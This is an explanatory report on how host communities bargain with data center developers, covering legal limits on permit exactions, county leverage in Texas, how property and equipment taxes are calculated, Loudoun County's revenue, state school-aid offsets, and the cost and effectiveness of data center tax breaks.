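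The town can also gain from such a contract. In the example, a believable promise not to raise the tax is worth up to $100 million to the developer, so the town can charge for it. But the town may lock in a payment that turns out to be too small. At 2.5 percent inflation, a flat yearly payment loses more than half its value over 30 years, and a payment that doesn't rise with investment can become trivial compared with the value of the campus. The World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* recommends periodic reviews, with automatic renegotiation if, for example, the local water supply changes. A developer will want those triggers to be narrow, since an open-ended review brings back the risk it signed the contract to avoid.

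The host community also loses bargaining power once it approves the project, because it can no longer refuse, so it needs binding promises before the vote. St. Louis's agreement for one data center includes projections of local tax revenue totaling $432.3 million over ten years. If revenue falls short, the developer owes $15,000 for every $100,000 missing. The payments would cover only a small part of the shortfall, but they give the developer a reason not to exaggerate when seeking approval.

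### What a government can demand for a permit

Even a town with a strong bargaining position can't legally charge whatever the developer would pay for a permit. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court has applied this protection to exactions in four main cases.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a family wanted to replace a beach bungalow with a larger house. The commission worried that the house would block the public's view of the ocean, but as a condition of the permit it required the family to let people walk across their beach. The Supreme Court struck this down because the condition lacked an "essential nexus," or link, with the purpose of the land use rule, as the Congressional Research Service's *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* explains. A condition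 has to address a problem that would have justified refusing the permit.

In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court also limited how much a city can demand. The owner of a plumbing and electrical supply store in Oregon wanted to expand, and the city asked for part of her land for a greenway and a bicycle path. The Court accepted that the greenway and path had some connection with flooding and traffic, but it found that the city had not shown "rough proportionality" between the size of its demand and the problems the bigger store would cause.

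The nexus test would normally let a county require a data center to repair the road its construction trucks use, but not to build a football stadium. The proportionality test would stop a town from charging a data center for a whole water treatment plant if the data center will use only a fifth of the capacity.

Courts had disagreed about whether the tests covered demands for money. Coy Koontz wanted to build on 3.7 acres of his land in Florida, much of it wetland, and offered to protect about 11 acres in return. The water district wanted him to build on only one acre, or else pay for improvements to public wetlands several miles away. He refused, and the district denied the permit. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) that the tests apply to demands for money and to permits denied because the applicant refused a demand.

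The majority observed that an owner will usually accept even an unreasonable demand if the permit is worth more than the demand costs. In the bargaining example, a developer with a $500 million advantage would pay $400 million for something unrelated to its project, but the tests prohibit that bargain. Under the tests, the host can recover about $50 million, the project's cost to the community. Exactions are therefore legally capped at roughly the economic minimum the host should accept, and the host can't use the permit to claim any of the $450 million surplus.

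The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024) concerned a $23,420 traffic fee that a California county charged for a permit to put up a prefabricated house. The county took the amount from a standard schedule, without calculating how much traffic the house would add. The justices ruled unanimously that the tests apply to conditions set by legislation as well as to those officials set case by case. They gave the example of an illegitimate demand in which a planning commission issues a permit only if the owner hosts its annual holiday party or pays for it at a pub.

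The Supreme Court left open how closely a standard fee has to fit each project. In July 2025, a California appeals court upheld the traffic fee, finding that good data and a reasonable method were enough without a separate calculation for each parcel, according to the law firm Best Best & Krieger (2025). George Sheetz, the homeowner, asked the Supreme Court to take the case again in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sheetz v. El Dorado, California* (2026). A town that wants to charge data centers for roads or pipes has good reason to publish a fee schedule and its supporting study before a developer arrives.

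### Taxes, contracts and conditions on tax breaks

A community that wants part of the surplus needs another way to get it. The most straightforward is the ordinary property tax, since the Supreme Court confirmed in Koontz that taxes are not takings. A town can collect far more in tax than a data center costs it, as long as it applies the tax lawfully.

A voluntary contract can also go further than an exaction. A company can lawfully promise $20 million for a community fund if it does so freely, and a contract with a residents' group involves no government demand. But it can be hard to tell whether an agreement is voluntary. The World Resources Institute describes local governments that make rezoning or a utility connection depend on signing an agreement, which looks much like an exaction. Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026) warns that a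 city that signs one must avoid terms that could lead to a takings claim. A developer in a hurry may still prefer paying to suing, because lawsuits can be slow; Sheetz was still in court nearly two years after winning at the Supreme Court.

Conditions on a tax break have a firmer legal basis. A developer normally has no right to an abatement, so if it dislikes the conditions it can pay the same tax as everyone else. But the majority in Koontz noted that the government can't use even an optional benefit to pressure people into giving up their constitutional rights. A town could not, for instance, offer an abatement on condition that the company stop criticizing the mayor. Asking for local hiring or a payment to the schools is legally much safer.

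State law can close these routes. According to the World Resources Institute, Tennessee bars local governments from requiring a community benefit agreement as a condition of state incentives or tax breaks, and Texas bars them from requiring or enforcing such agreements more generally. The value of a tax break also limits what a community can get in return for it, because a developer will not accept conditions costing $100 million to get an abatement worth $80 million.

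### Hosts with little to withhold

Texas counties generally can't zone land, so a tax break is nearly all they can offer or refuse a developer. Developers have noticed the lack of zoning. The Texas Tribune found that 12 percent of the state's existing data centers are outside city limits, compared with nearly half of those planned.

In Freestone County, the data center company CyrusOne withdrew its request for a tax abatement on the second phase of a project in June 2026. "We can't hold them to anything," Lloyd Lane, the county judge, who heads the county's governing board, told residents, according to the Freestone County Times (2026). Lane said that the company could now do as it liked as long as it obeyed environmental law. Without an abatement, the county lost its say over noise and water but will collect more tax. Someone who cares mainly about revenue could reasonably prefer that outcome.

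Hood County has tried harder to find other leverage. In July 2025, its county judge argued that a tax exemption might be the only leverage the county would ever have. The commissioners voted 3–1 to signal that they would waive property taxes for a company whose name and business they did not know. By the following spring, developers had proposed eight data centers there, and residents were demanding a halt. Commissioners twice voted down a moratorium. Before the first vote, a state senator had asked the attorney general to investigate counties that tried to impose one.

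The county has an unusual power to protect the watershed around a local lake. In March 2026, the commissioners used their development rules to cut the share of a site that large industrial projects could cover, from 50 percent to 10 percent. They also revoked their approval of one project's concept plan after a local water board refused to supply the project with water. That project's developer, Pacifico Energy, sued for at least $250,000, and the developers of two other projects sued over delays.

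Hood County has had mixed results so far. In June, its commissioners voted 3–1 to approve Comanche Circle, one of the largest proposals, with no conditions (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*). In July, a judge dismissed a suit that sought automatic approval of two other projects, so the county could keep reviewing them (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). According to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*, the decision did not broadly expand county powers. Most counties lack the planning authority that Hood was using.

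Hill County, which passed a one-year moratorium in May 2026, had less success. A developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the moratorium in June, The Texas Tribune reported. The pause gave officials some time to draw up a checklist for projects, but a county of 35,000 people could hardly risk a judgment of that size. Robert Paterson, who studies land use law at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Hays Free Press that he expected no other county to try a moratorium. Counties are asking the state for help instead. In the Texas Association of Counties' *County Leaders Call for Local Voice in Data Center Development* (2026), two county officials urge lawmakers to protect water supplies and give counties a meaningful say.

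Texas cities have much more to bargain with. San Marcos used its zoning code to ban data centers, according to *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control* (Ma, 2026). Lewisville, a Dallas suburb, requires a special use permit and two public hearings for each project, MultiState reports. Unlike a ban, a permit requirement lets the city decide which data centers to admit and gives developers a reason to negotiate.

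A city can lose that advantage through its own zoning code. If the code already allows data centers on a site, officials generally must approve any plan that meets the written standards, so the developer can build without offering anything more. Menomonie came close to this when it classed data centers as warehousing. Changing the code after a developer has applied may be too late, because many states let applicants keep the rules in force when they filed. Even a town that can still refuse a rezoning may have to defend the refusal in court. A developer sued Saline Township, Michigan, after it refused one.

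## How a data center becomes local tax revenue

Property tax is usually the largest payment a host community gets from a data center, but the amount is hard to predict from the project's announced cost. State law may exclude most of the investment from taxation, and servers lose taxable value as they age. NACo's *Counties face tax structure question on data centers* (2026) notes that the equipment inside a data center can add substantially to the value of the site. It lists three things that decide whether a project creates lasting public value: what the county can tax under state law, how much authority the county has, and what protections it secures before approval.

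### From construction cost to tax bill

Without tax breaks, the yearly bill has two parts:

- Real property tax = value of land and buildings × assessment ratio × tax rate
- Equipment tax = original cost × share still taxable at that age × assessment ratio × tax rate

A tax assessor may estimate a building's value from its construction cost, the rent it could earn or the prices of similar buildings. States let local governments tax a set share of that value, called the assessment ratio, which is 60 percent in West Virginia and 100 percent in Virginia. Tax rates are usually given in dollars per $100 of taxable value, so at a rate of $0.805, the owner of a building with a taxable value of $1 million owes $8,050 a year.

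Assessors rarely appraise individual servers. They take the price the company paid and apply a depreciation schedule, which lowers the taxable share each year. Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers* reports that Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes computer equipment on 50 percent of its cost in the first year, and that the share falls by 10 percentage points a year until it reaches 10 percent in the fifth year and stays there. Santa Clara County, California, starts at 73 percent, then drops to 47 and 30, and reaches 2 percent in the ninth year. Over a server's first three years, the taxable shares add up to 150 percent of its cost in Santa Clara and 120 percent in Loudoun. A county with a high tax rate and a fast schedule can collect less than one with a lower rate and a slow schedule.

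Whether an item is classified as part of the building or as equipment can also change how much tax is due. Some developers lease out a "powered shell," and the tenant completes the interior. VALTA (2023), an association of Virginia tax auditors, explains that assessors then value only the shell as real estate. Whatever the tenant installs to turn the shell into a data center counts as the tenant's personal property, including items that would normally be part of the building. In Loudoun, where the equipment rate is about five times the real estate rate, the tax on an expensive cooling system can be much higher in its early years if the tenant installs it.

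Many places tax servers lightly or not at all. Ohio and Pennsylvania exempt them, and Maryland lets each county decide, according to Conduit Street's *Counties Urge Local Say on Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). West Virginia taxes them on only 5 percent of their cost. *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026) calculates the tax on a planned $10 billion project in Berkeley County, with $4 billion of real property and $6 billion of servers and related equipment. At 5 percent, the equipment counts as $300 million. Applying the 60 percent assessment ratio to the combined $4.3 billion leaves $2.58 billion of taxable value, and a combined rate of about 2.42 percent brings in $62.4 million a year. Equipment makes up 60 percent of the investment but contributes only $4.4 million, or 7 percent of the tax.

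Several governments then divide the money, and West Virginia has a special formula for doing this with large data centers. Muchow calculates that the host county's schools would get $28.3 million of the $62.4 million and its commission would get $10.5 million, together 62 percent of the total. Another $17 million would go to a state fund for cutting income tax, and most of the rest would go to other counties, economic grants and the electric grid.

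Virginia's school boards can't levy taxes, so counties have to pass money on to them. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, gives its schools 57.23 percent of general revenue under a standing agreement. The county's *Budget Summary* (2026) proposed a transfer of $1.12 billion for fiscal year 2027, $127 million more than the year before. Virginia towns can also levy their own tax on top of the county's. Leesburg's budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.96 million from the town's tax on data center computers (Town of Leesburg, *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*).

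### Ten years of revenue from an invented campus

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a campus, with $300 million going to land and buildings and $700 million to servers. The county offers no tax breaks and uses Loudoun's depreciation schedule and tax rates, which are $0.805 per $100 for real property and $4.15 per $100 for equipment. The land and buildings keep their value. The company either runs the same servers for ten years or replaces them all at the start of year six, at the same price.

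| Year | Equipment exempt | Equipment taxed, servers kept | Equipment taxed, servers replaced in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.4 million | $16.9 million | $16.9 million |
| 2 | $2.4 million | $14.0 million | $14.0 million |
| 3 | $2.4 million | $11.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 4 | $2.4 million | $8.2 million | $8.2 million |
| 5 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 6 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $16.9 million |
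| 7 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $14.0 million |
| 8 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $11.1 million |
| 9 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $8.2 million |
| 10 | $2.4 million | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Total | $24.2 million | $82.3 million | $111.3 million |

Taxing equipment more than triples the county's revenue even if the company never buys another server. A place that exempts equipment often taxes real property at a higher rate, which narrows the gap. At 2 percent, the land and buildings would bring in $60 million over the ten years, and the revenue would be steady.

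In the county that taxes equipment, revenue falls by more than two-thirds between the first year and the fifth. Officials who budget on the first year's figure will face a shortfall by the third. Replacing the servers adds $29 million over the decade, but the company decides when to do it. If it replaced them every three years, which Walczak says is common for AI, the total would rise to about $143 million. Companies can also respond to the tax by keeping old servers longer or by waiting until just after the assessment date to install new ones.

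In a guide for counties, NACo lists tax base growth from continuous reinvestment in equipment as a benefit of data centers. In the example, however, reinvestment only restores the tax base to its original level. The base grows only if the company spends more on each generation of servers than on the last, or builds more data centers. If the company replaced a fifth of the servers every year, the county's revenue would eventually level out at about $11.1 million a year, the same average as before but without the swings.

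Where a town can't tax servers, it may still be able to tax the electricity they use. De Soto, Kansas, charges a fee on every kilowatt-hour sold in the city and also collects sales tax on electricity. Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers* reports that the mayor expects these to bring in $10 million a year from a proposed 600-megawatt data center, more than the city's $8.8 million budget. Property tax would add only about $2 million a year, after a ten-year abatement. Revenue from electricity doesn't fall as the servers depreciate, but it depends on the data center using as much power as the developer predicted.

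### Values on the tax roll

The example assumes that the assessor values the data center at its construction cost. In Fulton County, Georgia, assessments have been much lower than the figures developers announce. AJC's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* found that the county valued a four-building QTS campus at about $223 million, although company officials had called it a multibillion-dollar investment. The county valued another operating data center at $16 million, not much more than the $10.9 million its owner had paid for the site three years earlier.

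Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, thinks appraisers ignore the values developers give when they ask for tax breaks. The county's chief appraiser says its commercial assessments meet state standards. An older analysis of large commercial properties in general supports Bene. Of 264 that sold in the county between 2015 and 2018, about two-thirds went for at least 50 percent more than the county's valuation that year. But part of the gap between developers' figures and data center appraisals may exist because announced investments include servers, which may belong to tenants who owe a separate tax.

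Revenue also arrives later than the announcement suggests. Annual property tax from another QTS campus, in Fayette County, rose from $36,000 when planning began in 2021 to $1.2 million with one building complete. The head of the county's development authority expected residents to start noticing the benefit in 2027 or 2028. A county can protect itself against low values and delays by writing a minimum value into its agreement. WPR's *Local leaders see data centers as revenue boon* describes such an agreement in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft promised $1.4 billion of property value by the start of 2028. If Microsoft falls short, it owes the village the missing value or $15 million, whichever is less.

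Nobody has a long record of how data center buildings hold their value. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* (2026) collected taxable values for data centers in six counties, including Loudoun, Fulton and Arizona's Maricopa, to look for trends between 2021 and 2026, but some of the series had missing years. The study concluded that the factors behind property values vary especially widely for data centers, and it called its figures early indicators that local governments should keep following. The figures leave out equipment tax, so they can't show the steep decline in the worked example.

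Five years of data on buildings, from a period when demand for them was soaring, can't support a 20-year revenue forecast. Lynn McKee, director of the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that nobody knows what a data center built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years. If new servers need more power or a different kind of cooling, an old building may be worth little more than its land and grid connection.

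### Loudoun County

Developers and local officials often cite Loudoun County, a Washington suburb of roughly 440,000 people, as proof that data centers can help a local budget. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year, which is about $3,000 per resident. Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* put the 2019 figure at a little over $250 million. The money has helped build 32 schools, including a $144 million high school, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

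The percentage of the county's revenue attributed to data centers depends on which revenue is counted. *Workloads Watts Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025) puts data centers at 38 percent of revenue in the general fund, the county's main budget, on less than 3 percent of the county's land. *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), a civic group's summary, puts them at 45 percent of local taxes, which excludes money from other sources, such as state aid.

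Homeowners have gained mainly through a lower tax rate. Without the data centers, the county would have had to charge a higher rate or spend less. In 2016, the county charged $1.145 for every $100 a property was worth. By 2025 it charged $0.805, or 30 percent less, according to county figures in Columbia Gorge News. Bills have not fallen by nearly as much because houses are worth more. If a house rose in value from $500,000 to $750,000 over that period, its annual bill would have risen from $5,725 to $6,038. The county kept the rate at $0.805 for 2026, and Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner's bill would still rise by about $141.

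Cutting the real property tax rate also lowers the tax on data center buildings. For that reason, an official in Louisa County, Virginia, said he would never support such a cut, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*. He prefers rebates for residents, so that businesses continue to pay the full rate. Loudoun has limited the loss by keeping its equipment rate at $4.15 while cutting the rates on real estate and cars.

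Loudoun County now worries about how much it relies on one industry. Loudoun Coalition calculated that data centers make up 71 percent of the county's business property and provide 69 percent of the new tax revenue in the 2027 budget. In 2026, the taxable value of commercial and industrial real estate rose by 31 percent, while that of homes rose by 2 percent. Because the equipment in data centers loses value every year, the county has had to keep approving new ones to maintain its revenue, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Many residents no longer want them. A retired teacher on a fixed income said at a county open house that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop them.

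Revenue is also hard to predict, because it depends on what dozens of companies decide to buy. In 2023, Loudoun County's administrator told supervisors that the county would collect "a lot" more than planned, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Supervisors were considering a fund that would hold about 10 percent of data center tax revenue to cover years when collections fall below projections. The county would have three years to replace any money it took out. Supervisors created the fund that year, and the 2026 budget proposal would add $47.7 million to it, Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reported.

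Ten percent of this year's revenue would be $130 million. Robert Wertz, the county's chief tax assessor, told Marketplace that the fund is meant to cover a bad forecast. $130 million is enough for that, but it would not cover a lasting decline. In the worked example, revenue falls by 17 percent between the first and second years alone, though it would fall much less sharply in a county with many data centers of different ages.

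Loudoun's new six-year construction plan also pays for more work directly out of local taxes, $1.25 billion compared with $903 million in the plan of two years earlier, and uses what Loudoun Coalition calls "excess" data center taxes in place of new borrowing. This is sensible when revenue is uncertain, because a county can postpone a road much more easily than it can stop paying teachers. The county also has some time to adjust, because 44 million square feet of data centers are under development in addition to the 53 million already built.

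Few other places can expect to repeat Loudoun's experience. Its data centers grew up along a fiber-optic backbone that early internet companies used in the 1990s, and America Online put its headquarters there. Networks could connect to each other cheaply in one place, so each new data center made the area more useful to the next. Neighboring Prince William County has come closest to following Loudoun. It expects $549.7 million from data centers and related computer equipment in fiscal year 2027, up from about $52 million in 2020, Potomac Local reports.

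A rural town with enough power can attract a very large campus even without a fiber cluster nearby. But a single campus may not attract others, and its servers may all age together. The town's revenue would then resemble the table above much more than it would resemble Loudoun's. Chamber of Progress, a think tank funded by technology companies, compared Loudoun with Prince William and noted that Prince William has a higher property tax rate and spends less per pupil, according to Royal Examiner. The comparison is weak evidence about data centers, since Prince William also has many of them and Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the country.

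Other Virginia counties have raised their equipment tax rates after data centers arrived. Henrico County went from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 in 2025, according to AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers*. Prince William raised its rate on computers from $2.15 to $3.70 in 2024, and Prince William County (2025) expected equipment to remain its largest source of data center revenue. According to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, the rate later rose to $4.15 and then $4.50, and supervisors cut the real property rate from $0.906 to $0.865 in the same budget as the increase to $4.50.

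### When new value does not mean new spending

A data center can double a town's tax base without doubling its budget. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had just over $1 billion of taxable property when its mayor told WPR in 2025 that one data center could add $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion. If the city needed $10 million a year from property tax, it would have to charge $1 per $100 of property value with $1 billion of property, but only $0.40 if a data center added $1.5 billion. Existing owners would pay 60 percent less, the data center would pay $6 million, and the city would have no more to spend than before.

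A levy limit can force this result because it caps the total property tax a government collects, so a larger tax base lowers the rate. Wisconsin lets cities and counties raise their levies roughly in line with the value that new construction adds, so Port Washington could spend some of the gain. Its schools have less choice because the state caps what a district gets per pupil from property tax and general state aid combined, and a data center brings few pupils. Unless voters approve more in a referendum, most of the gain in the school tax base goes toward lower rates.

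If the data center is in a TIF district, residents may have to wait for either benefit. Beaver Dam planned to issue bonds for about $10 million of public infrastructure and up to $100 million of development costs, and repay them with the property tax from Meta's project. Until the city repays the bonds, that revenue can't pay for teachers or lower tax rates.

State aid to schools also reduces the local gain from a data center. In Texas, the state works out how much each school district needs, mainly from the number and needs of its pupils, then subtracts what the district's basic school tax should raise. Suppose a district needs $50 million and raises $20 million, so the state pays $30 million. If a data center adds $10 million in local tax, the state pays $20 million and the district still has $50 million. A district that raises more than its calculated need has to give up the excess, under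 a system called recapture. School taxes that repay construction debt stay in the district, so a data center can help pay for school buildings more easily than for teachers' salaries.

Virginia uses a measure of local wealth called the Local Composite Index to decide what share of basic school costs each county or city must pay. Real estate counts for half of the index, residents' income for 40 percent and taxable retail sales for 10 percent. If a county's basic school costs are $100 million a year and its required share rises from 30 to 40 percent, it loses about $10 million a year in state money. Data center buildings raise the index, but servers don't, because the index counts real estate and not business equipment. Virginia counties can therefore tax servers without losing school aid, which makes the equipment tax even more valuable to counties that host data centers.

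These offsets stop a district with the power lines to attract a data center from having far better schools than one without, and they spread some of the gain to taxpayers across the state. But they also make it possible for a headline figure for school taxes to greatly overstate what the host's schools will gain. Before negotiating, a town needs to ask the state how much aid its schools would lose. A company's voluntary payment to a school foundation generally doesn't count in the aid formula, so it can be worth more to local pupils than a larger amount of tax.

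### Business rates in England

English councils have less to gain from a data center than most American counties do. A national agency estimates the rental value of commercial property, not counting servers, and the central government sets the rates at which that value is taxed. Councils together keep about half the revenue from this tax, called business rates, and the government moves some of that from areas with a lot of commercial property to areas with little. In April 2026 it reset the system for the first time since 2013, returning to the national pool much of the growth that individual councils had been keeping. A higher rate also took effect that month for properties with a rental value of £500,000 or more, which would include any large data center, but the host council can't decide how much of the extra money it gets. The main exceptions are designated sites in freeports and investment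 zones, where councils can keep all the growth in business rates for 25 years, so a council with a data center on one of those sites has a much stronger financial reason to welcome it than a council a few miles away.

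## Tax breaks, what they cost and whether they are needed

Few large data centers in the United States pay all the tax they would owe under ordinary rules. The Texas Tribune counts 37 states that offer tax exemptions for data centers, mostly from sales tax, and cities and counties often cut property tax as well. Supporters say these breaks attract projects that would otherwise go elsewhere. If so, a government gives up very little, because it could not have taxed a data center built in another state, but if the projects would have come anyway, it loses all the revenue the break exempts.

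### How each tax break works

A state sales-tax exemption is open to any project that meets the conditions, and the host community has no vote on it. Virginia generally requires a company to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs paying at least 1.5 times the prevailing average wage, as Wingfield explains in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). Texas requires $200 million and 20 jobs from a data center of at least 100,000 square feet. The Texas exemption covers only state sales tax, but Virginia and Georgia also exempt data centers from local sales tax, so their towns and counties lose revenue because of a state decision.

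The government that grants a project a local tax abatement may not be the one that loses the most revenue. Suppose a data center owes $10 million a year in property tax, of which $6 million would go to the school district and $2 million each to the county and the city. The city grants a 75 percent abatement that applies to all three, and the developer agrees to pay the city $2 million a year as a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT). The city gives up $1.5 million in tax and gets $2 million back. The schools lose $4.5 million, the county loses $1.5 million, and neither gets any of the PILOT. Some states prevent this by letting each government decide whether to abate its own tax, or by requiring the city to share the PILOT.

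With tax increment financing (TIF), the data center pays its full property tax, but most of the money goes to the TIF district. If a site was worth $5 million before development and $505 million afterwards, then at a 2 percent tax rate the usual recipients still get $100,000 a year and the district gets $10 million. If the district spends that on a road the town needed anyway, the town has lost nothing, though the schools may have lost revenue. If it reimburses the developer's construction costs, the effect is much the same as an abatement.

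Missouri cities can reduce a data center's taxes by owning it on paper. Under Chapter 100 of the state's statutes, a city issues bonds to pay for the buildings and equipment, takes title to them and leases them back to the company. City property is exempt from property tax, so the company pays only rent and whatever payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) it has negotiated. The company usually buys the bonds itself, so its rent comes back to it as bond payments and the city owes nothing out of its own taxes. When the lease ends, the company typically buys the property back for a token sum. The school district and other local bodies that tax property lose their revenue from the project, apart from any share of the PILOT.

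Texas has two main kinds of local agreement. Chapter 312 of the tax code lets a city or county abate property tax on new value for up to ten years. Chapter 380 of the local government code lets a city make grants to a company, often by collecting the tax and then paying part of it back. Chapter 381 gives counties a similar power. These rebates can last much longer than ten years. A company can combine either kind of agreement with the state sales-tax exemption, according to Compute Law Blog.

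School districts, which levy the largest property taxes in Texas, no longer offer data centers tax breaks. A program called Chapter 313 let them limit a project's taxable value, but it expired at the end of 2022, according to the Texas Comptroller's *Report of the Texas Economic Development Act* (2025). The program's replacement does not cover data centers.

### What the state exemptions cost

Official figures for the exemptions are hard to compare because some include local sales tax and others do not.

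| State | Tax forgone in a year | Period | Local sales tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $1.94 billion | Fiscal year 2025 | Included |
| Texas | At least $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2026 | Outside the exemption |
| Illinois | About $1 billion | Reported in 2026, without a fiscal year | Exempt; may or may not be in the figure |
| Georgia | $474 million | Fiscal year 2025 | Exempt but not in the figure |

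The Virginia figure comes from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which adds up the savings companies reported. Nobody independently checked their numbers. The total rose by half in a year, from $1.29 billion in fiscal year 2024.

A lower figure of $1.6 billion, which MultiState traces to the state's annual financial report, also appears in debates about Virginia. Local sales tax probably explains the difference. Virginia's local governments get 1 percentage point of the tax, and 1 percent of the $33.2 billion in exempt purchases is $332 million, almost exactly the gap between the two figures. Local governments therefore bore about a sixth of the cost. The state also sets aside part of its sales tax for education. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, estimated that data center tax breaks cost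 Virginia's schools more than $250 million in 2025 (Perez, *Virginia schools losing millions from data center tax breaks*).

Georgia's figure understates the total loss because it counts only the state's 4 percent sales tax, and counties and cities add their own. If the local rate averaged 3 percent on the same purchases, local governments gave up another $356 million.

These tax breaks now cost far more than legislators expected. When Virginia renewed its exemption in 2016, it expected to forgo $56.6 million in 2021, according to The Commonwealth Institute. Texas officials once projected a cost of about $180 million over two years, then raised the projection to more than $3 billion in 2025. One of them told senators in July 2026 that the next estimate would be "significantly higher," Red River Radio (2026) reported. A city negotiating an abatement knows roughly how much it is offering, but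 the cost of an uncapped state exemption depends on how much companies buy.

Data centers accounted for $2.7 billion of the $5.2 billion in economic development incentives that Virginia gave businesses between fiscal years 2015 and 2024, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). The Commonwealth Institute reports that five companies received 82 percent of the benefit from the data center tax exemption.

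### Local agreements in Texas

Local tax breaks are harder to add up than state ones because each city or county signs its own agreements. In November 2026, Cobler and Keemahill published the first such count for Texas in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*. They reviewed the local tax agreements that the state comptroller had collected and found 53 covering 34 data centers. Under these agreements, cities and counties were giving up at least $1 billion. The agreements guaranteed a total of 465 jobs, and about half of the agreements had no job requirement.

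That comes to more than $2 million for each guaranteed job. The cost per job created is likely to be lower, since companies expect to employ many more people than they promise in writing. But because the guarantees are low, a city has little to enforce if the jobs never appear.

El Paso accounts for more than half of the $1 billion. Four years ago, lawyers for Wurldwide, LLC, which turned out to be Meta, told officials there that the company would go elsewhere without a large tax break. They agreed to cut its property tax by 80 percent for 35 years, a break worth a projected $550 million, in return for 50 jobs, according to Planetizen's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), which republished the investigation. Meta's planned investment has since grown from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion. Because the tax break is a percentage, it grows with the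 investment and will be worth much more than officials projected.

El Paso officials say the city will still collect $16.7 million a year from Meta. If that is the 20 percent of city tax that Meta still owes after its tax break, El Paso is giving up about $67 million a year, about twice the $33 million deficit it projects for 2028. Whether the tax break made the city poorer depends on whether Meta would have built there without it.

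Fort Worth expects to return at least $271 million to Meta over 20 years, so these two agreements make up roughly four-fifths of the total. The count is probably too low because data center companies often sign through shell companies, as Meta did in both cities, and many local governments left out financial details that state law requires them to report.

Some Texas counties sign Chapter 380 and 381 agreements for data centers mainly because they have little other leverage. The advocacy group Public Citizen found 33 such agreements, and county leaders told the group that they did not want to give away their tax base.

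### What governments disclose

Residents of many states can't find out what the tax breaks cost. Hong (2026) reports in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* that Good Jobs First found at least 14 states that failed to disclose the revenue they lost to data center tax breaks. Illinois used to publish a yearly figure for its exemption but stopped in fiscal year 2023, while the number of projects with the exemption was growing from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024.

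States that publish totals for their tax breaks may still withhold the figures for each company. The Texas comptroller refused to give The Texas Tribune those figures, citing a law that protects competitive business information. Virginia's tax department is allowed to publish only combined figures. Withholding company figures makes it hard for a town to judge a developer's offer, because the town can't see how much the developer is already saving on state tax.

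By July 2026, Texas had also audited only about 20 of the 138 data centers with its sales-tax exemption, and six of those had violated its terms, according to The Texas Tribune. At least four had not created the required number of jobs, which is just 20 for the smaller category of data center. The companies have to repay the tax. The state may have chosen likely offenders to audit, so the rest may not have the same failure rate.

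### The but-for share

The but-for share is the share of subsidized investment that would not have come without the subsidy. Suppose a state gives ten $1 billion campuses tax breaks of $50 million each. It spends $500 million to subsidize $10 billion of investment, or 5 cents per dollar. But if the but-for share is 10 percent, nine of the campuses would have come anyway, so the state spent $500 million to bring in $1 billion of additional investment, or 50 cents per dollar.

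The calculation also shows why the phrase "lost revenue" is inaccurate. The state lost $450 million on the nine campuses that would have come anyway, but it didn't lose $50 million on the tenth, which would not have come without the tax break. MultiState raises this objection to the $1.6 billion figure for Virginia, saying the projects would probably not have concentrated there without the exemption. The objection is correct in principle, but its importance depends entirely on the but-for share.

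Estimates of that share vary widely. In 2018, Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in general and concluded that incentives probably change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive them. In *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), Virginia's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), estimated the share for the state's data center exemption at 90 percent. The state's tax department says that a later JLARC analysis put it as high as 100 percent. In Georgia, researchers at the state university estimated 30 percent, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary by the state auditor (DOAA).

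The exemption's effect on Virginia's tax revenue depends heavily on which estimate is right. The state tax department expects state and local governments to collect $5.35 billion in tax over five years from the investments and jobs of data center companies with the exemption in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The companies saved $3.23 billion through the exemption. Without it, governments would have collected both amounts, or $8.58 billion, if every project had still come, but only about $860 million if 90 percent of the investment had stayed away.

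| But-for share | Tax collected without the exemption | Effect of offering the exemption |
|---|---|---|
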